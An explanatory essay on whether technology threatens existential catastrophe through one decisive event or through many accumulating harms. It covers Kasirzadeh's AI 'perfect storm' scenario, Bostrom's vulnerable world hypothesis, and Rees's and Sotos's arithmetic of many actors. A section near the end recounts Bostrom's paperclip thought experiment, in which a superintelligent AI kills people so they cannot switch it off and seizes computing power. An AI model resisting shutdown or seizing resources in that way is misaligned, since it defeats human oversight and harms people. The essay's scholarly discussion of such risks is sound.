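# Whether modern technology threatens catastrophe through many smaller harms or through one decisive event

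## What the question asks, and the meanings of aggregate risk

Existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its long-term prospects. Researchers have treated the subject as a separate field since about 2002, and much of their work concerns technologies still in development, above all biotechnology and artificial intelligence (AI). They disagree about how such technologies would cause a catastrophe. In one scenario, someone engineers a pathogen that spreads faster and kills more often than any natural one, it gets out of the laboratory by accident or by design, and civilization ends within months. In another, smaller harms accumulate over decades. Cyberattacks shut down hospitals and power grids every few years, laboratories leak pathogens, people stop trusting officials and one another, and the institutions that used to repair the damage run short of money and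 competent staff. Eventually, a drought or banking crisis no worse than one an earlier generation survived causes the weakened civilization to collapse.

*Governing Boring Apocalypses* (Liu, Lauta and Maas, 2024) calls an event like the pandemic a "one-hit-KO" risk. It accepts that such an event would be enough to end civilization, but argues that civilization could also end more slowly without one, and that researchers have neglected the slower routes. Other writers think the emphasis on single events is right. A third group expects societies to absorb most of the harm in either case.

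### The basic terms

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or an irreversible loss of humanity's long-term prospects. The idea goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2002 defined an existential risk as one whose outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A global catastrophe does very great harm across the world but leaves humanity able to recover. The distinction depends on recovery rather than the number of deaths. A plague that killed half of humanity would be a global catastrophe if the survivors could rebuild, while a disaster that killed far fewer people would be existential if society could never rebuild.

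Researchers have not agreed on how much harm makes a catastrophe global. In *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a review for two international bodies concerned with disasters and science, Sundaram and Mani (2025) list proposed thresholds of 10 million deaths, 10% of the world's population, and 25%. They settle on 10%, which almost no event in history has reached. Covid-19 killed about 7 million people, or perhaps 20 million, and the influenza of 1918 killed at most 100 million, or 5.4% of the people then alive. The Black Death qualifies, and perhaps so does a much-disputed prehistoric population crash that some researchers link to the eruption of Mount Toba. Arguments about worse disasters than these have to rely on smaller ones, models or theory.

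The debate centres on a distinction between decisive and accumulative risk, which Kasirzadeh (2024) drew for AI in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* but which also applies to other technologies. Decisive risk is the risk that one large, abrupt event causes an existential catastrophe by itself. (The philosopher Toby Ord uses the word "catastrophe" to mean "a single decisive event".) Accumulative risk is the risk that smaller disruptions build up and weaken society until a trigger causes a collapse from which it cannot recover.

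That second definition uses three more terms. Resilience is a society's ability to withstand a shock and recover from it. A trigger is an event that makes an already weakened system collapse, but that a healthy system would have survived. A cascade is a chain of failures in which each failure causes the next. For example, one power station fails, its load shifts to neighbouring stations, and they fail too.

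Systemic risk arises from the connections between parts of a system rather than from any one part. *Global systemic risk*, a page by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, lists three ways it emerges: drivers of risk interact, local shocks cascade, and slow stresses wear down resilience. Only the last takes a long time. A cascade can run through a well-maintained but tightly connected power grid in an afternoon, so a systemic risk need not be accumulative. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, accordingly divides systemic risks into decisive and accumulative ones.

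### Four meanings of "in aggregate"

Diffuse risk is a general name for danger spread over many sources, actors or events. Writers who say that such danger threatens civilization "in aggregate" may mean any of four things, and they do not always say which.

Aggregate risk may mean many chances of one large disaster. Suppose that a thousand groups could each release a civilization-ending pathogen, and that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing so in any year. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one release is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿᵗ, where n is the number of groups, p is each group's yearly chance and t is the number of years. That comes to about 1% in a single year and 39% over fifty. These figures are illustrative, not estimates, and better defences would lower p. Bostrom calls a technology that makes extreme destruction this accessible "moderately easy bio-doom", and the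 same arithmetic applies to the cosmologist Martin Rees's worry about destructive power passing into many hands. The danger comes from many sources, but a single release could cause the catastrophe, even in a society that was healthy the day before.

Small harms may also just add up. Greenhouse gases are the usual example, since no single emission matters much but the total changes the climate. Bostrom calls the general case "worse global warming", a world in which a great many actors each have a reason to do something slightly damaging and the combined effect devastates civilization. It is hard for harms to add up to that scale when the damage heals between events. A hundred pandemics, each with Covid-19's toll of 7 million, would kill 700 million people, about 9% of the world's population in 2020. That is just short of the 10% threshold for a global catastrophe, and well short of an existential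 one. Carbon dioxide is more dangerous than this comparison suggests because it stays in the air and the damage does not heal.

Where harms interact, each one changes what the next can do. Imagine a cyberattack that cuts power to a region. Hospitals have fuel, engineers have spare transformers, people believe the emergency broadcasts, and the region recovers in two weeks. Twenty years later earlier attacks have used up the spares and earlier official lies have used up the belief, and the same attack leads to looted depots and an outage that nobody ends. Liu and colleagues put the relation as a formula:

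Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

The hazard is the external source of danger, vulnerability is the weakness inside human systems, and exposure is the contact between the two. The terms have no agreed units, so the formula can guide thinking but cannot be used to calculate risk. Because it multiplies the terms, an unchanged hazard carries twice the risk if past harms double the vulnerability. If the terms were added, the hazard would contribute the same amount as before. Accumulative risk, in Kasirzadeh's sense, needs this interaction. Her comparison with greenhouse gases is therefore a little misleading, since emissions can do great harm simply by adding up.

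The last meaning is disempowerment without collapse. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a world in which companies and governments replace human workers and decision-makers with AI because the AI is cheaper or better. In this world, labour's share of American national income, which has stayed near 60% for over a century, drifts towards zero. People may remain rich through shares or state payments, and the economy grows, but it serves them less and less because it no longer depends on their work. The paper calls this relative disempowerment, and distinguishes it from absolute disempowerment, in which people can no longer afford necessities. The relative version is an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition, since humanity would have permanently lost its potential, but not under Sundaram and Mani's working definition, which requires extinction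 or irreversible worldwide collapse.

Each of these meanings of aggregate risk needs its own evidence. A rising number of laboratory leaks is evidence of risk from repeated chances if some of the leaks could start a pandemic, but it does not show whether leaks erode public trust. Proof that cities rebuild after disasters would weaken the case for interacting harms, but it would not change the fifty-year calculation for pathogen release, because nobody could rebuild after a fatal release. Kulveit and colleagues expect strong economic growth even as people lose influence, so growth would not show that society is resilient to that loss.

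The literature does not keep these meanings apart. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists the erosion of shared knowledge, mass unemployment, value lock-in and enfeeblement together as "accumulative" systemic risks. The first two could plausibly weaken a society before a trigger, while the other two need no trigger. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) applies the term to risk that develops through repeated exchanges between users and AI systems, which might harm many people without bringing any society near collapse. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, groups Kasirzadeh's scenario with that of Kulveit and colleagues as "gradual", but Kasirzadeh's ends in a breakdown and the other may end in prosperity under somebody else's control.

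### From single hazards to systems

Researchers came to study diffuse risk gradually. In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, Beard and Torres (2024) divide the field's history up to 2020 into a long prehistory and three later "waves", or research paradigms. During the prehistory, scientists alarmed by developments in their own fields warned of particular dangers. Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein wrote about hydrogen bombs in 1955, and Carl Sagan about nuclear winter in 1983. These scientists tended to follow one causal chain at a time, for example from nuclear war to firestorms, to soot in the stratosphere, to famine. Beard and Torres call this the etiological approach because its users sort risks by cause.

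The first wave began with Bostrom's 2002 paper. Bostrom cared about the very large and very good future that humanity might have, so he classified catastrophes by how they would forfeit it. In a "bang", intelligent life dies out in a relatively sudden disaster. In a "whimper", an advanced civilization drifts until almost nothing people value remains. The field's founding paper therefore included a slow route to existential catastrophe. Even so, researchers studied hazards one by one, from supervolcanoes to self-replicating nanobots, and looked for ways to stop each. Beard and Torres point out that this approach works only if few causal pathways lead to disaster and researchers can model them simply enough to block them.

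Effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good, drove the second wave. Many of its members adopted longtermism, the view that the long-run future deserves great moral weight because most people who will ever live may live then. They brought money and new institutes. Ranking causes by importance, neglectedness and tractability led many of them to focus on controlling superintelligent AI, and it also drew attention to extreme biological risks.

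Researchers in the third wave asked why a shock becomes a catastrophe. In 2014 the risk scholar Seth Baum and the earth system modeller Itsuki Handoh framed the danger as crossing a threshold beyond which humanity's resilience fails. Karin Kuhlemann, a lawyer and philosopher, complained that the field preferred "sexy" risks, which are sudden, technological and easy to assign to a discipline, over "unsexy" ones such as soil erosion or unsustainable public finances. In 2018 Shahar Avin and colleagues at Cambridge broke each catastrophe into three parts: a critical system that fails, a mechanism that spreads the damage worldwide, and a failure to prevent or limit it. On this analysis, an asteroid becomes a global catastrophe because nobody could deflect it, its dust spreads across the sky, and food production then fails. This breakdown is useful in practice because a measure that protects food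 supplies after an asteroid strike also helps after a volcanic eruption or a nuclear war. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Cremer and Kemp went further and called the field's early approach too flawed and risky to rely on.

Beard and Torres say outright that the third wave did not displace the others. They estimated that a large portion of the field's scholars, maybe a significant majority, were longtermist effective altruists at the time of writing. Individual scholars also moved between waves. Bostrom, for example, later wrote about civilization's vulnerabilities, though he named each one after an imagined technology. Beard and Torres took part in the history they describe, and they place Torres's work in the third wave. They document a change in what researchers chose to study, which is not evidence about which catastrophe is more likely.

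### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement is about recovery. Suppose a country needs five years to repair the damage from a shock. Damage won't accumulate if shocks arrive every ten years, but it will if they arrive every three, because each one hits before repairs are finished. Accumulative risk depends on shocks arriving faster than they can be repaired, or on damage that never heals. Jedlička objects that the gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse, and leave out the conflict and organized resistance that would slow or reverse the process. Kasirzadeh allows for local recoveries but assumes that fragility grows overall, which is the assumption in dispute. Kulveit and colleagues instead expect resistance to fail because people lose their economic and political leverage at the same time.

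A separate question is whether defences keep pace as the ability to do harm spreads. This matters most when the risk comes from repeated chances of disaster, because the total then depends on how many people could cause one and how likely each is to do so. Cheaper tools raise the number of people, while vaccines, security patches and policing lower the chance that any one of them succeeds. Modest changes in either factor can move the forecast from negligible to alarming. A society's record of recovering from ordinary disasters cannot settle how large the risk is if the disaster is one that no society survives.

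The remaining question is whether the distinction between aggregate and decisive risk should change what governments and researchers do. Liu and colleagues warn that a government that blocks a few spectacular hazards may gain a false sense of security while the underlying weaknesses remain. Someone who worries mainly about decisive risk can answer that a government that tries to fix every weakness may have too few resources left to stop the one event that matters. The choice matters most for measures that serve only one purpose, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA or rebuilding trust in courts. It matters much less for a food reserve, which would help after a single great disaster or during a long decline.

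## The view that danger grows as destructive power spreads to many people

During the Cold War, only a few governments could have destroyed civilization. An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard and expensive to make, and other countries can often detect attempts to make them. Some technologists and scientists argue that biotechnology and computing remove this barrier, because someone who wants to alter a virus or write malicious software mainly needs knowledge, which can spread to many people. If they are right, the danger can grow even if people become no more malicious or careless, because more of them are able to cause a disaster.

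### From states to individuals

Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made a well-known early case for this view in his *Wired* article *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). He compared two groups of technologies. Governments had developed nuclear, biological and chemical weapons in their own laboratories, using rare materials, secret information or large facilities. Companies were developing genetics, nanotechnology and robotics for sale, and Joy expected that individuals or small groups could misuse these with knowledge alone. He called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".

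Joy's argument depends on self-replication. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, an engineered organism can keep multiplying after its release, so a small act can do enormous damage. He worried about accidents as well as attacks. His example of an attacker was Theodore Kaczynski, the American "Unabomber", who killed three people in a 17-year bombing campaign. Joy thought it lucky that Kaczynski was a mathematician and not a molecular biologist, since with different training he might have killed far more people. Joy also thought the breakthrough to "assemblers", machines that build objects molecule by molecule, would quite likely come within twenty years, but it still has not. The argument now rests mostly on biology and computing.

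The cosmologist Martin Rees, then Britain's Astronomer Royal, discussed this danger in his book *Our Final Century*. In *A planet on the brink of oblivion*, an article published just before the book, Rees (2003) imagined "millions of independent fingers on the button of a doomsday machine", a world in which one person's mistake or irrational act could kill everybody. He has since used the phrase "error or terror" for these two dangers.

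He returned to the subject in his book *On the Future* (2018). In a Carnegie Council podcast about the book, also titled *On the Future* (2018), he said his worry about biology and computing was that "whatever can be done will be done somewhere by someone". Governments can pass rules for laboratories, but he expects them to enforce those rules worldwide even less successfully than they have enforced drug and tax laws.

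In the conference paper *Existential Risks*, Rees reasoned that extremists with definite political aims would probably avoid using a pathogen, because they could not predict whom it would kill. A fanatic who believed there were too many people on the planet would have no such reason to avoid it. The argument therefore concerns very few people with unusual motives, plus a much larger number of ordinary researchers who might make a mistake.

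### What Rees's fifty-fifty estimate covers

*Our Final Century* became famous for Rees's estimate that "our present civilisation" had no better than even odds of lasting until 2100, as quoted in Tickell's review of the book, *A darker future for our pale blue dot*. Rees explained in an interview, Vision's *Our Fragile Future*, that he meant a 50% chance of a setback to civilization as bad as a catastrophic nuclear war, and that he thought it unlikely that everyone would die. His estimate does not cover whether the survivors could recover.

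Others have often turned the number into odds of extinction. The publisher's description reproduced in QBD Books' *Will the Human Race Survive the Twenty-First Century?* gives "our species" a 50/50 chance. The introduction to Undark's later interview, *On Humanity’s Tenuous Future*, says Rees gives humanity only a marginal chance of surviving the century. The book's British subtitle, which asks whether the human race will survive, makes the mistake easy to make. The Independent's *Our Final Century by Martin Rees* correctly reported the estimate as the chances of "our civilisation" and called it more or less a guess. That seems fair, since Rees told Vision that the even odds showed how open-minded he was about the outcome. The number also covers nuclear war between states and environmental disasters, so it is not an estimate of the danger from individuals.

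Rees's later statements mostly keep the same distinction. In 2018 he told Undark that it was "most unlikely" that the species would be wiped out, but that people would be lucky to avoid major setbacks to civilization. He sounded bleaker in an interview with the New Statesman (2022), calling this century special because it may be the one in which "we as humans destroy ourselves". On the podcast Keen On America, some time after October 2024, he said that the prospect of a catastrophe in the next 10 or 20 years was perhaps higher than ever, though he was very sceptical that AI would take over. *Multidisciplinary teams seek ways to mitigate existential threats* (Feder, 2026), an August article in *Physics Today*, reports that his worst nightmares are an engineered pandemic and a breakdown of the global networks for electricity and the internet. Rees offered no new odds there, but he pointed out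 that outsiders can detect a nuclear weapons programme, whereas "a lone person in a lab can create a pathogen".

### The arithmetic of many actors

The formula given earlier for many independent chances of disaster applies to individuals as well as groups. If N people could each cause a disaster, and each has a probability q of doing so in a given year, the yearly chance of at least one disaster is

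1 − (1 − q)ᴺ

Suppose, again only for illustration, that q is one in a million. With 10,000 able people, the chance of a disaster is about 1% a year and about 39% over fifty years. These are the same chances as in the earlier example of a thousand groups, each of which was ten times as dangerous as one of these people. With a million able people, the chance of a disaster is about 63% a year, and the chance of avoiding one for a decade is about 1 in 22,000.

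When q is small, the total risk depends almost entirely on the product of N and q. If the number of able people grows a hundredfold, each of them must become a hundred times less likely to cause a disaster for the total risk to stay the same. Halving the rate of malice and carelessness would be a great achievement, but a doubling of N would cancel its effect on the total risk.

In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, the physician John Sotos (2017) used this arithmetic to ask how long a technical civilization, on Earth or elsewhere, is likely to last once biotechnology is widespread. His model has two inputs, E and P, which correspond to N and q. He assumes that both stay constant and that the first use of the technology ends civilization. The chance that civilization still exists after y years is then (1 − q)ᴺʸ. The median lifetime is about 0.7/(Nq) years, and the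 mean is always less than 1/(Nq). A civilization "ends" in this model when it can no longer communicate across interstellar space, even if some of its people survive.

To get an idea of N, Sotos searched PubMed, a database of biomedical research, for work on "genetic techniques" from 2008 to 2015. He found about 585,000 publications and 1.56 million author names, about 180,000 of which appeared on five or more publications. He says that far fewer people actually engineer organisms, and he does not claim that all these authors could end civilization. He treats them as a pool of skilled people, from which a few innovations could quickly produce 10,000 people able to end civilization. If each of those 10,000 had a one-in-ten-million chance of doing so each year, civilization would have a 1% chance of ending within about ten years and a 50% chance within about 700.

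In Sotos's most worrying scenario, hospitals treat cancer with viruses built for each patient, and a million employees worldwide might engineer such viruses every working day. To keep the chance of disaster below 1% over ten years, each employee's yearly chance of causing one would have to stay below one in a billion, which Sotos thinks may be impossible "given human nature". If the number of people able to cause such a disaster grows by only 1% a year, a civilization that would otherwise have a median lifetime of 600 years has one of about 190.

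The database search gives some information about N but none about q. If all 180,000 frequent authors were able to end civilization, a yearly chance of one in ten million each would give civilization a median lifetime of just under 40 years, and one in a billion would give just under 4,000. Nobody has measured which is closer to the truth. Sotos's conclusion that human civilization has a median survival time of "decades to centuries" depends on values of q that he chose because they seemed optimistic.

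### Testing the assumptions

The formula assumes that people act independently of one another and that each person's behaviour is independent from year to year. Suppose instead that one person in a million is dangerous and the rest would never do harm. Among 10,000 able people, the chance that even one is dangerous is about 1%, and it does not grow to 39% over fifty years unless many new people keep acquiring the ability. But if people learn the skill in order to use it, the risk is far higher, because the able group is not a random sample. Sotos notes that a single able person who is certain to act reduces civilization's expected lifetime to zero.

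Some influences, such as a published recipe or a better safety culture, may raise or lower q for everyone at once. When nobody knows the common value of q, putting an average into the formula overstates the risk. Suppose 10,000 people are able to cause a disaster, and q is equally likely to be one in ten million or one in 100,000. The chance of a disaster within fifty years is about 5% in the first case and 99% in the second, so the overall chance is about 52%. That is still high, but well below the 92% given by using the average of the two values of q.

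If q stays constant, disaster is certain in the long run, however small q is, but this isn't necessarily true if q falls. If the total risk starts at 1% a year and halves every ten years, the chance that a disaster ever happens is about 14%. Sotos also uses his model to explain why astronomers have found no other civilizations, since after 80 median lifetimes only about one in 10²⁴ would remain. That explanation works only if nearly every civilization goes thousands of years without reducing its risk.

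Most attempts at something difficult fail, but the formula counts only people who succeed. Sotos allows for this by including in N only those who can both make or obtain a weapon and deliver it, but outsiders can count trained people much more easily than people with that full ability. If 10,000 people each had a one-in-a-million chance of trying each year, and one attempt in a thousand worked, the risk over fifty years would be about 0.05%, compared with 39% if every attempt worked. Researchers have begun trials of how much AI helps beginners in biology. Such help could affect both the number of attempts and their success rate.

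A successful attack might also leave civilization standing. Sotos describes an earlier model, published by J. Cooper in 2013, in which ten billion people each have a yearly chance of one in ten million of releasing an agent that kills about half the population. Extinction takes 8,000 years on average, but these inputs imply attacks at a rate of about a thousand a year at the start, which would kill well over 99% of people within the first year and end civilization in any familiar sense. The species lasts so long presumably because a small population contains few attackers and has time to regrow between attacks.

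The assumption most open to dispute is that defences never catch up. Critics who expect defences to evolve along with threats reject it. Sotos replies that a defence against one pathogen may do nothing against the next, and that if there were a million possible attacks and each took a year to counter, the danger would last a million years. He adds that inventing a vaccine is not enough, because people must detect the outbreak, identify the agent, and then test, manufacture and distribute billions of doses before the disease takes hold. His point about distribution is strong, but the million separate attacks are a supposition, and they would matter less if one measure worked against many pathogens, as clean indoor air or good masks might. Cooper had also used a theorem by the computer scientist Fred Cohen to argue that no treatment can stop all possible invasive, self-replicating code. Sotos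 doubts whether the theorem strictly applies to biology. Even if it does, a defence that stops most pathogens and slows the rest could still allow civilization to survive.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) places the spread of destructive power within a wider theory. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, gray ones are moderately harmful or mixed, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People have never drawn a black ball, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and they cannot put a ball back once it is out. As an example of a black ball, he imagines that physicists in the 1930s had found a way to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. The secret would eventually have gotten out, and somebody in almost every large city would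 have had the means to destroy the city.

The vulnerable world hypothesis holds that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point "make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilization leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. The present world is in that condition, which has three features:

- States cannot watch people closely enough to reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law.
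- No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate on global problems, particularly when their security is at stake.
- People have a wide range of motives, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. An event at that threshold would be a global catastrophe but not necessarily an existential one. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

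He distinguishes four types of vulnerability. In Type-1, destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual can devastate civilization. In Type-2a, powerful actors have strong incentives to use enormously destructive weapons, for instance because whoever strikes first will survive. Type-2b is the "worse global warming" case described earlier, in which many slightly harmful acts add up. In Type-0, a technology carries a hidden danger that nobody recognizes before using it.

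These types differ in whether the danger has diffuse causes (many possible actors) and whether it has diffuse effects (many separate harms that add up to devastation). Type-1 has two rows in the table below because Bostrom includes both technologies that make moderate harm extremely easy and technologies that make extreme harm moderately easy.

| Type | Bostrom's example | Diffuse causes? | Diffuse effects? |
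|---|---|---|---|
| Type-1, moderate harm per attack | "Easy nukes": hundreds of people each destroy a city | Yes | Yes |
| Type-1, extreme harm per attack | "Moderately easy bio-doom": one of many able groups releases a pathogen that kills billions | Yes | No |
| Type-2a | "Safe first strike": a nuclear power attacks before its rival can | No | No |
| Type-2b | "Worse global warming": billions of people each add a little to the damage | Yes | Yes |
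| Type-0 | "Surprising strangelets": a physics experiment unexpectedly destroys the planet | No | No |

Bostrom thinks that halving the number of people willing to cause a disaster would cut the overall Type-1 risk by only 5% or 10%, whereas in the many-actors formula it roughly halves a small risk. His estimate is lower because nobody knows how destructive the next black ball will be. One willing person might be enough to devastate civilization, or it might take thousands. Halving the number of willing people helps only if the original number was just enough. If each order of magnitude is about equally likely, a factor of two covers about 10% of a range of three orders of magnitude and 5% of a range of six, which matches his figures. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would be willing to cause such a disaster whatever the threatened punishment, which is more than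 8,000 people in a world of eight billion.

For this reason he doubts that changing people's motives could stabilize a vulnerable world, and he thinks that halting technology altogether would be unrealistic and disastrous. He does favour narrower steps, such as having a few closely monitored companies make synthetic DNA so that nobody needs a machine of their own. The only general protection he finds against Type-1 is policing that can stop almost any individual in time. He illustrates this with a "freedom tag", worn around the neck, that sends continuous video and sound to a monitoring system. He says almost nothing about the downsides because readers already know them. Any estimate of risk should still include them, because a government with such a system would be very hard to remove. Rees sees the same difficulty and told Feder that he worries about how to eliminate the biological risk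 "without intrusive surveillance".

Rees has also described how the spread of destructive power could do gradual damage. His 2003 article suggests that a world in which millions of people could trigger doomsday may, like a very high house of cards, be too unstable ever to exist. He expected that long before technology went that far, millions of people would be able to cause events on the scale of the worst terrorist attacks of the time. The attacks would keep coming, the media would amplify them, and people would know that nobody could prevent the next one, until society "corrodes and regresses". This is an accumulative risk, and supporting the claim requires evidence that repeated attacks leave societies weaker, which the many-actors formula cannot provide.

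Which of the two outcomes is more likely depends partly on how the technology develops. If tools and attackers improve gradually, smaller attacks will probably come first, doing damage but also giving governments some warning. If a single discovery lets a small team make a pathogen that kills billions, there may be no smaller attacks to learn from. Thousands of groups might then have that ability, but one release would be enough to cause a catastrophe as sudden as a nuclear war.

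## The view that many small AI harms could add up to collapse

Rees's picture of a society that corrodes under repeated attacks needs an explanation of how the damage from one shock carries over to the next. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, has offered one for AI that covers everyday commercial and political uses as well as attacks. Her paper on decisive and accumulative risk, published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2025, starts from a division among people who worry about AI. Some study what they call social risks, such as deepfakes, biased algorithms, mass surveillance and lost jobs, while others study extinction. As an example, Kasirzadeh cites a 2023 interview in which the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said his concerns "are different" from those of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, which he did not consider "existentially serious".

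Kasirzadeh argues that social risks can accumulate into existential ones. For that to happen, disruptions must leave society lastingly weaker, a fairly modest shock must then be enough to bring it down, and it must be unable to rebuild. She includes only social harms that are "critically significant" and leaves defining that threshold to later work. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* suggests that such harms might get too little attention because people can picture one catastrophic event more easily than damage that builds up through daily use.

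### From a disturbance to a collapse

Kasirzadeh takes her method from systems analysis, which studies how the parts of a system act on one another. She treats the whole world as the system and concentrates on the economy, politics and the military. She follows a disturbance through four stages.

The initial perturbation might be a software bug that makes one AI model give wrong answers. The error then spreads as other automated systems use those answers or developers train new models on the corrupted data. In the third stage, called compounding or cascade, the effects grow as they spread. Each system may add its own mistakes to the ones it receives, or an effect may return to its source and strengthen it. For instance, a government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with more surveillance, which weakens democratic institutions. Finally, the system reaches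 a threshold where one more small disturbance changes it abruptly.

The physical and financial systems Kasirzadeh cites do behave this way. In 2003, failures spread through power grids in North America and Europe, and small errors have set off chains of automated trades. Public trust may work differently. A power line has a known capacity and fails when the load goes too far above it. Kasirzadeh gives no equivalent figure for trust in courts or elections, and it isn't obvious that one exists.

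The four stages alone do not explain a decline over decades, because a cascade can be over in an afternoon. Kasirzadeh adds that disruptions reduce the system's ability to correct itself, so each new one is more likely to do lasting damage. Her hypothesis depends more on this claim than on any of the four stages.

### The perfect storm

Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a thought experiment she calls "the perfect storm MISTER". MISTER stands for Manipulation, Insecurity, Surveillance and lost Trust, Economic destabilization, and Rights infringement. In the scenario, set in 2040, AI assistants help people with most decisions, and even mirrors and refrigerators exchange data over the internet.

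The assistants make manipulation easier. They tailor propaganda to each person and adjust it as the person responds, and each success makes that person easier to mislead. Fake videos and documents become so common that rational public debate is nearly impossible, and people cannot tell whether a message came from a relative. Criminals break into household devices, at first to steal identities and later to build botnets, which are networks of hijacked machines that flood a target with traffic. The botnets attack power grids and communication networks, and each attack is slightly more sophisticated than the last. Private laboratories with minimal expertise use AI to develop deadlier pathogens.

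In one hypothetical future, surveillance spreads through both democracies and dictatorships, and people censor themselves because they may be watched. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Few new jobs have replaced them because AI systems maintain and improve themselves. Companies resist the taxes that would fund an adequate basic income, and the richest 0.1% own more than 70% of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc, and automated trading makes markets more volatile. AI systems also single out people for unfair scrutiny and leave them little privacy.

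In Kasirzadeh's scenario, an AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents at once, and billions of people lose electricity. Financial markets, already unstable, collapse. People protest and riot, and years of disinformation have divided them so deeply that they struggle to restore order. Once-minor errors in AI systems grow worse in the turmoil and disrupt hospitals and communications. Governments are too busy with crises at home to coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Kasirzadeh concludes that recovery would be "extremely challenging" and that irreversible collapse would be a real possibility.

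The table below separates the evidence that she gives for each step from what she supposes.

| Step | Evidence in the paper | What Kasirzadeh supposes |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Research on how recommendation systems influence users' choices | Public debate becomes nearly impossible |
| Insecurity | A company's test of whether AI could design chemicals like the nerve agent VX | Hijacked appliances threaten national grids, and small laboratories make deadlier pathogens |
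| Surveillance and lost trust | Phone hacking of opposition politicians in Greece, spyware in Poland, and studies of self-censorship | Surveillance becomes almost universal and democracies weaken |
| Economic destabilization | Economists' differing views on AI and jobs, and past failures in automated trading | 40% of jobs disappear without replacement, and the world economy splits |
| Rights infringement | Little beyond the surveillance cases | Lost rights make society less able to cope with a crisis |
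| Grid attack, market crash and riots | The 2003 blackouts, in which failures spread through a grid | Attackers black out three continents at once, and markets and public order fail |
| War and irreversible collapse | None | Governments cannot cooperate, wars spread, and nobody rebuilds |

Some of this evidence is narrower than the step it supports. The VX test, which Urbina and colleagues reported in 2022, concerned poisons, which do not multiply or spread from person to person as pathogens do. Kasirzadeh also writes that a 2024 study by Murray and colleagues found self-censorship "correlating directly" with AI surveillance across several societies. According to its title, the study was qualitative research in Uganda and Zimbabwe. Such research can show how people experience surveillance but is poorly suited to measuring a correlation.

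She documents the individual harms much better than the connections between them, but an accumulative catastrophe depends on those connections. Parts of the scenario also have no clear role in its ending. Nobody releases the engineered pathogens, and the blackout would presumably cause much the same chaos even if AI systems had respected everyone's privacy.

A long chain of events is also less likely than it seems. If each of the seven steps had an 80% chance of following from the ones before, the whole chain would have about a 21% chance. At 50% per step, the chance would be less than 1%. These numbers are only illustrative, and they count against this story more than against the hypothesis, since society might collapse in many other ways.

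### How the scenario differs from a takeover

Kasirzadeh contrasts the perfect storm with a takeover by an artificial superintelligence (ASI), a system whose abilities exceed those of humans. Her main example is Bostrom's thought experiment about an ASI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The ASI might kill people so that they cannot switch it off, then use their bodies and everything else within reach as raw material.

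The takeover and the perfect storm differ in where the harm starts, how it spreads and how it develops. The takeover starts with a single ASI, which could reach nearly every system that people rely on, from factories to energy grids. As it seizes computing power, it gets better at seizing more, and nothing limits its growth in the way that a shortage of prey limits the number of predators. In the perfect storm, many ordinary AI systems each cause local trouble. They affect particular clusters of institutions, and the damage spreads where those clusters connect. Over years, the separate disruptions interact and society slowly loses its ability to correct them.

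These contrasts fit her two examples well, but other scenarios could combine the features differently. For example, many AI systems could fail together within hours, or a single powerful one could take decades to gain control.

### Two objections that Kasirzadeh answers

Civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity or its long-term prospects, so a critic might say the perfect storm is not existential. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected than any earlier one. She points to Covid-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies, supply chains and daily life around the world.

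Her reply shows how a collapse could spread to every country. That would make recovery harder, because there might be no intact neighbour to send help or preserve lost skills. But her reply doesn't explain why the survivors could never rebuild. Covid-19 is an awkward example for her, since it reached almost every country and governments and economies survived.

The other objection is that the accumulative model is too complex to predict anything. Kasirzadeh answers that complexity is an advantage, because the real world is complex too, and that researchers could monitor critical thresholds and run simulations. She is right that simplicity does not make the paperclip story more accurate, but a model can closely resemble the world and still be impossible to test. Researchers would need to say which quantities to measure and what result would count against the hypothesis. Otherwise any outcome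 could fit it, since even a good decade could be explained as a temporary recovery.

She acknowledges much of this, writing that researchers still have to build models of the feedback, check them against historical data, and look for early signs that a system is near a threshold. Proponents of the decisive hypothesis have not tested it directly either, which somewhat supports her modest claim that there is "no inherent reason" to think the accumulative hypothesis less plausible.

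### Whether the blackout is itself a decisive event

The perfect storm would be an existential catastrophe only if something permanently prevented recovery. Survivors of the blackouts and wars would still have farmland, books, tools and strong reasons to rebuild. Kasirzadeh doesn't say what would stop them over the following centuries. The wars could turn nuclear, or someone could release one of the engineered pathogens, but either might itself be a decisive event. As written, the scenario describes a very severe collapse, probably a global catastrophe, but doesn't establish whether the collapse would be permanent.

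The trigger has a similar problem. It is supposed to be modest, but the attack in her scenario strikes three continents at once and cuts off electricity to billions of people.

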